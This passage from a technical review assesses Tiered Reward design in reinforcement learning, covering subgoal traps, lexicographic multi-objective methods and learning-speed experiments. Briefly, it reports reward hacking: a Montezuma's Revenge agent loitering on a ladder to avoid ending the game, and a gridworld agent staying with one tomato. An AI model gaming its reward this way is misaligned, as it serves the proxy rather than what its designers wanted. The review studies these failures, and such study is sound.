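Zhou and colleagues summarize the theorem as saying that the agent visits the worst tier as little as possible and every other tier as often as possible. That is too strong, because an agent that spends more time at the goal has less time for the subgoals. For the same reason, the theorem cannot rank two policies that both avoid the bottom tier unless they spend the same amount of time in each of the other tiers.

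### When a subgoal beats the goal

Even where the ratchet works, it may lead the agent away from the goal. With the same three rewards, suppose the agent starts in a −11 state. Going left takes it to a −1 state that it can never leave, which is worth −11 + 0.9 × (−10) = −20. Going right takes it to another −11 state and then the goal, which is worth −11 + 0.9 × (−11) = −20.9. The agent therefore goes left and never reaches the goal, which was two steps away.

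This follows from the rule, which makes one more step in a tier worse than an endless stay in the tier above. If the designer had treated all the states before the goal as background at −1 per step, going right would be worth −1.9 and going left −10, so adding the subgoal tier created the problem. Zhai and colleagues find a milder version of this trade-off, in which rewards for subgoals reduce computation but can make the agent miss the shortest path.

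Designers should therefore be careful about which states they count as progress. In several experiments, Zhou and colleagues define tiers by the number of horizontal and vertical moves to the goal, ignoring walls, so a walled-off corner near the goal belongs to a high tier. An agent may prefer to enter that corner, and if the only way out leads down a tier, the agent will stay there.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) analyzes a related problem, in which a reward function mixes what a person wants with the means of getting it. Its example has three states. The agent begins in a common state, where the reward is 0, and leaves it with only a small probability ε per step. It then enters an instrumental state, where the reward is −1. From there it can reach a terminal goal, which gives a large reward M and returns it to the common state. The person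 wants a high average reward per step.

Let M be 100 and ε be 0.01. Going round this cycle earns about 0.97 per step. Suppose the reward function mistakenly gives 5 for the instrumental state. Under this reward function, staying there earns 5 per step and the cycle earns only about 1.03, so the agent stays. Its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible average. Marklund and colleagues prove in their Theorem 1 that even slight mixing of this kind has the same result if M is large enough and ε small enough. They conclude that an environment is vulnerable when the agent cannot visit the rewarding states often but can easily keep visiting states that are valuable only as steps toward them.

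They point to an agent that played the video game Montezuma's Revenge with a learned reward function. It stayed on the top rung of a ladder that it should have used to get a key, because completing the level would have ended the game and the rewards. A gridworld agent in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) behaved similarly. It was supposed to water all the tomatoes, but its learned reward function rewarded every entry into a tomato state instead of only the first, so it stayed with one tomato.

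A Tiered Reward protects against this kind of loitering. The agent would receive a penalty for each step on the ladder, and reaching an absorbing goal would end the penalties, so it would move on if it could do so without dropping a tier. For the tomatoes, the designer could base the tier on the number already watered, as with the flags.

But the protection depends on the goal being absorbing. In Marklund and colleagues' example, the goal sends the agent back to the start, which the k-tier definition does not allow. If a designer still used tiers there, with −11 for the common state, −1 for the instrumental state and 0 for the goal, staying in the instrumental state would be worth −10 at γ = 0.9. Visiting the goal once and then returning to the instrumental state would be worth about −83, so the agent would stay in the instrumental state, as it does with the mistaken reward.

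### Keeping ranked objectives separate

Exponential spacing encodes a ranking in a single number. The alternative is to keep a separate reward for each objective and build the ranking into the learning algorithm. This avoids exchange rates between objectives, which a single reward cannot avoid when outcomes are uncertain.

With known transition probabilities, the algorithm in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) first finds the actions that are best for the top objective, or within a small tolerance of the best. It then optimizes the next objective using only those actions, and continues the same way through the remaining objectives in order.

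*LPPG-RL* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) addresses the harder case in which the agent has to learn by trial and error and can choose from a continuous range of actions. For each objective, the method estimates the gradient, which is the direction of policy change that improves that objective fastest. It then takes the gradient of the lowest-ranked objective and changes it just enough that following it does not, to a first approximation, harm any higher-ranked objective.

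They tested the method on a flat map with an obstacle in the middle. The agent's first priority was to stay on the map, its second was to avoid the obstacle, and its third was to reach a goal. Two earlier methods for ranked tasks collected more reward for the goal but failed to avoid the obstacle, while the new method completed all three tasks. With two goals behind the obstacle, swapping their ranks changed which side the agent preferred to pass on.

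Even when the objectives are kept separate, the agent can settle near a low-ranked goal early in training, because it has seen few states and its gradients are unreliable. Qiu and colleagues address this by training on a randomly chosen number of the top objectives at each update. Without that step, the agent did better on the lower-ranked of the two goals. Their convergence theorem allows for an optimum that is only local, and their method assumes a fixed order of priorities. A Tiered Reward is easier to use in one respect, because it works with any ordinary learning algorithm.

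Developers of language models face the same choice. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation*, Jang, Campos and Qi (2026) want a model's answers to mathematical problems to be correct first and concise last. They object that a fixed weighted sum lets a large enough gain in conciseness make up for a loss of correctness. They train specialist models and check each of the main model's answers against the objectives in order. The specialist for the first objective that the answer fails to meet then supplies the correction, minus any part that conflicts with higher-ranked specialists. In a test with four specialists, the main model kept about 90 percent of their gains in accuracy and in correct reasoning, compared with about 57 percent for the next-best method. They call the method a local heuristic and do not claim that it finds the best policy under the ranking.

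## Experiments on learning speed

Two reward functions can have the same optimal policy and still differ greatly in how fast an agent learns it. Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022) studied these differences before the tiered paper, in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*. They chose a target policy on the small lava grid and drew about 10 million random reward functions, each giving every state a reward between −1 and 1. Only 5,000, or 0.05 percent, made the target policy optimal. They then trained an agent on each of the 5,000 for 10,000 steps, and the number of steps at which it rated the correct action highest varied widely.

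The agent used Q-learning, which estimates the discounted reward that will follow each action in each state. After each step, it moves the estimate for the action it took toward the reward it received plus the highest discounted estimate for any action in the next state.

### Action gap and subjective discount

Sowerby and colleagues relate learning speed to two quantities. The action gap is the difference in value between the best action in a state and the second best. If the gap is wide, small errors in the value estimates don't change which action looks best. The subjective discount measures how far ahead the agent has to look. It is the lowest value to which the environment's discount factor can be reduced with the target policy still optimal. On the lava grid, random reward functions with a low subjective discount reliably led to fast learning.

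In a chain of 60 states with the goal at the far end and a discount factor of 0.95, the action gap at the start is 0.0024 if the only reward is +1 at the goal. With −1 per step and nothing at the goal, the gap is 0.0485. The start is 59 steps from the goal, so one wasted step lowers the return by γ^59 under the step penalty but only (1 − γ)γ^59 under the goal reward, which is one-twentieth as much. Combining the two rewards adds the gaps, giving 0.0509. The step penalty and the combination both led to much faster learning than the goal reward alone, in line with a 1993 analysis by Sven Koenig and Reid Simmons.

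Sowerby and colleagues then placed 19 subgoals along the chain, one every three states. In one version, every subgoal had a reward of −0.7, while the goal had a reward of +1 and all other states −1. In the other, they used a linear program to set subgoal rewards that rose toward the goal. The rising rewards led to much faster learning than the constant ones, which did worse than having no subgoal rewards.

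With the constant rewards, an agent stepping back and forth beside a subgoal gets −0.7 every second step, while an agent heading for the goal gets it only every third. Near the start, heading for the goal is only slightly better, with an action gap of about 0.004. If the subgoal reward were −0.65, going back and forth would be better. The subjective discounts are consistent with this. Sowerby and colleagues require an action gap of at least 0.01. To reach it, the constant rewards need a discount factor of 0.951, slightly above the environment's 0.95, while the rising rewards need only 0.823.

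Giving every state its own reward doesn't always speed up learning. The linear program lowered the subjective discount to 0.213 this way, but another reward function of the same kind, with an action gap near zero, performed much worse. The lowest subjective discount isn't always the best either, since the linear program's rewards worked best at an intermediate value on the lava grid.

The linear program requires the target policy and the transition probabilities, and a designer who has both could usually program the policy directly. Some of the methods in Devidze's *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) similarly rely on an expert who already knows the optimal policy and its value function. A Tiered Reward also rises toward the goal, but the designer needs only the tiers and the discount factor.

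### The Flag Grid

Zhou and colleagues compared Tiered Reward with two baselines. The action penalty pays −1 per step until the goal, which pays +1, the same combination as on the chain. Tier-based shaping adds a bonus to the action penalty for each step from a state s to a state s′:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here Φ(s) is the tiered reward of state s. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced bonuses of this form in 1999. The discounted bonuses cancel along any run, apart from a constant that depends on the start state, so they don't change which policy is optimal. Tier-based shaping therefore uses the same tiers to guide the agent's learning while keeping the policy that is optimal under the action penalty.

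The first test used the four-flag Flag Grid, where moves work 80 percent of the time and are random otherwise. Zhou and colleagues trained Q-learning agents with 30 random seeds per reward and tracked how long they took to reach the goal. When all estimates started at zero, agents with the Tiered Reward learned fastest. Agents with tier-based shaping were orders of magnitude slower than even those with the action penalty.

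Shaping did so badly because of the zero initial estimates. Under a step penalty, every action the agent tries soon has a negative estimate, so the untried actions look better and the agent explores them. Shaping reverses this. At γ = 0.9, a state with no flags has a tiered reward of −1,111.1, so a step that stays in that tier pays a bonus of

0.9 × (−1,111.1) + 1,111.1 ≈ +111.

Even after the action penalty, the agent gains about 110 for standing still, so whatever it tries first looks very good and it has no incentive to try anything else.

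The same problem appears when Φ(s) is added to each of the shaped agent's estimates. The sums follow exactly the Q-learning updates for the action penalty alone, as Eric Wiewiora showed in 2003, so shaping from initial estimates of zero is the same as learning the action penalty from initial estimates of Φ(s). In the lowest tier, those initial estimates are −1,111.1, although no policy can do worse than −10 under the action penalty.

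To make the comparison fairer to shaping, Zhou and colleagues repeated the test with every estimate starting at 100,000, so that untried actions looked attractive under all three rewards. Tiered Reward still performed best, as it did at other discount factors between 0.85 and 0.99 and with initial estimates of 1,000 and 10 billion.

This removes the handicap but also obscures most of the hint. With Zhou and Littman's learning rate of 0.9, the first update lowers an estimate by roughly 9,000, while the potentials of two states differ by at most 1,111. Shaping is equivalent to choosing initial estimates, so its influence fades as the agent learns, whereas the penalties in a Tiered Reward recur at every visit.

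A gentler potential would have been a better control. For example, Φ could be −5 with no flags, −4 with one, and so on up to 0 at the goal. This potential uses the same knowledge, but standing still with no flags would earn a reward of −0.5 per step instead of 110. Zhou and colleagues did not report such a test. Their result shows that Tiered Reward beats shaping with the potential they used, but it is much weaker evidence that tiers work better as rewards than as hints. The comparison with the action penalty is even weaker evidence about the spacing rule, because the action penalty contains no information about the flags.

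### Varying the number of tiers

Zhou and colleagues next varied the number of tiers in four small environments, with a discount factor of 0.9 and 300 seeds.

| Environment | Task | Chance that a move works | Basis for the tiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | Walk along 90 states to the far end | 80% | Distance to the goal |
| Grid | Cross an empty 9 × 9 grid | 80% | Distance to the goal |
| Frozen Lake | Reach the goal without falling into a hole | 33% | Distances to the goal and the start, weighted 2:1 |
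| Wall Grid | Go around walls and avoid lava | 80% | Distances to the goal and the start, weighted 2:1 |

Zhou and Littman counted the steps an agent needed to first reach the goal. More tiers led to faster learning. Tiered Reward consistently beat the action penalty and was at least as good as tier-based shaping, often much better. The results were similar with RMAX, an algorithm that builds a model of the environment from experience and assumes that any action it has tried fewer than a set number of times (here three) earns the maximum reward.

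The two-tier case serves as a control in these tests. With two tiers, a Tiered Reward is simply a penalty of 0.1 per step until the agent reaches the goal, so comparing it with more tiers should show how much the extra knowledge helps. However, each new tier also makes the largest penalty about ten times larger, from 0.1 with two tiers to 1,111.1 with six, while the initial estimates stayed at 100,000. Some of the improvement could therefore come from larger penalties overcoming the initial estimates sooner. The RMAX results don't rule this out, since Zhou and colleagues set the algorithm's assumed maximum reward to 100,000 as well.

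The time to the first arrival is also a narrow measure, because it doesn't reflect how good the agent's eventual policy is or how many times the agent fell into a hole on the way.

### Learning from images

The 2024 paper's main addition was three tasks in which the agent sees images: EmptyGrid, an 8 × 8 room; FourRooms, a 19 × 19 grid with gaps in the walls between rooms; and DoorKey, where the agent must fetch a key and unlock a door. The agents learned with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm that trains a neural network to choose actions. Zhou and colleagues ran each reward with 30 random seeds and trained each agent for 200,000 steps. To compare agents trained on different rewards, they scored them all with the tasks' original reward, which is 0 for failure and up to 1 for success, with higher scores for reaching the goal faster.

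With three tiers, agents learned fastest under Tiered Reward on all three tasks. In FourRooms, they started more slowly than agents trained with tier-based shaping but overtook them later. Results in FourRooms varied a lot between seeds under every reward.

Adding tiers had mixed effects. In EmptyGrid, learning became faster and steadier as the number of tiers rose from three to nine. In DoorKey, seven and nine tiers did about equally well, and both clearly beat three and five. In FourRooms, however, five tiers were best, and learning was slower with seven and slower still with nine. Every version still learned faster than both baselines.

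Zhou and colleagues attribute the slowdown to reward scaling. To keep training stable, they divided all rewards by the size of the largest penalty, which put them between −1 and 0. The table gives their five-tier example, with the constant δ set to 5.

| Tier | Reward at γ = 0.99 | After scaling | Reward at γ = 0.5 | After scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (goal) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −5 | −0.00000099 | −5 | −0.067 |
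| 3 | −505 | −0.0001 | −15 | −0.2 |
| 2 | −50,505 | −0.01 | −35 | −0.467 |
| 1 | −5,050,505 | −1 | −75 | −1 |

At γ = 0.99, the top tiers are almost indistinguishable after scaling, so the agent can hardly tell the last subgoal from the goal. Zhou and colleagues therefore used γ = 0.5.

But that choice weakens their explanation for FourRooms. They argue that the rewards in the higher tiers shrank to between 10^−6 and 10^−15, but those figures are for γ = 0.99. With nine tiers and γ = 0.5, the scaled rewards just below the goal are −0.0039, −0.0118 and −0.0275. (Their table has −0.2258 for the last one, but −35 divided by 1,275 is −0.0275.) Noise in training might hide values this small, but they are not numerically equal.

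Walls may be part of the reason. The tiers in FourRooms ignore walls, so an agent can get stuck behind one if the way to the gap leads down a tier, and more tiers create more boundaries where this could happen. The extra tiers helped in EmptyGrid, which has no such walls. This is only a guess, but it would be easy to check by repeating the test with distances measured around the walls.

### Was γ = 0.5 fair to the baselines?

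Zhou and colleagues list one discount factor, 0.5, for the image tasks and no separate one for the baselines, so the baselines presumably used it too. This puts the action penalty at a severe disadvantage. At γ = 0.5, wandering forever is worth −2. Reaching a goal 20 steps away is worth

−2 + 3 × 0.5^20,

which is better by about 0.000003. No learner is likely to notice such a difference. At ten steps it is still only 0.003.

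Tiers make the task much easier at γ = 0.5. With three tiers, the scaled rewards are 0, −0.33 and −1. An agent in the bottom tier, five steps from the middle one, gains about 0.04 by going there, even if it never gets farther. A low subjective discount lets the agent make the right choice without looking far ahead. Tiers do provide this benefit, but this discount factor exaggerates it.

The main comparison did not need such a low discount factor. With only three tiers and γ = 0.99, the scaled rewards would have been 0, −0.0099 and −1, which a neural network can probably handle. A fairer test would choose the best discount factor for each reward separately. The experiments on images are good evidence that Tiered Reward works with PPO, but rather poor evidence of how much better it is than an action penalty.

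The experiments also leave out half of the problem that the theory addresses. EmptyGrid, FourRooms and DoorKey contain walls and a locked door but nothing fatal, so an agent can't trade a higher chance of success for a higher risk of disaster. Frozen Lake and Wall Grid have fatal states, but the time to the first arrival doesn't measure the risk of reaching one. The learning curves don't show whether the trained policies were Pareto-optimal.

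### Later work

Other researchers don't appear to have published tests of the rule since 2024. Two papers from 2026 use the name for separate ideas. *Learning to Compress Time-to-Control* rewards an agent that manages chronic disease when a patient reaches each of three milestones, and subtracts the costs of its actions. In *SSL*, the tiers are score levels for training language-model agents, and continuous scores made the training signal 2.1 to 3.5 times as variable as four levels did.

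*Hindsight Relabeling is All You Need for Reach-Avoid Learning* (Li and Zitnik, 2025) is a better guide to measuring the trade-off between reaching goals and avoiding hazards. Their method, RADT, learns from recordings of random behavior, without any rewards. In one test, a robot arm has to reach a point while staying out of a box-shaped region. They report how often the arm reaches the point and, separately, what share of its steps fall inside the box. A single combined score would fix the relative weight of the two measures in advance, and they think the right weight depends on the situation and the user.

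With the smallest box, RADT reached the point in 98.9 percent of episodes and spent 4.9 percent of its steps in the box. AM-Lag, the strongest competing method, reached the point less often (95.0 percent) but also spent less time in the box (1.1 percent of steps). With a box 25 percent wider, RADT did better on both measures, even though Li and Zitnik had retrained only AM-Lag for the new size. RADT reached the point in 98.3 percent of episodes and spent 16.4 percent of its steps in the box, compared with 95.5 and 25.5 percent for AM-Lag. Each figure is an average over three seeds.

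The tiered paper's definition of dominance is stricter than this because it compares policies at every step, not only over whole episodes. One could test for it directly in Frozen Lake by training agents with several penalties for the holes and recording, at each step, the share of runs that had reached the goal and the share that had fallen in. Zhou and colleagues plotted these shares for a few fixed policies on the lava grid, but not for agents that were still learning.
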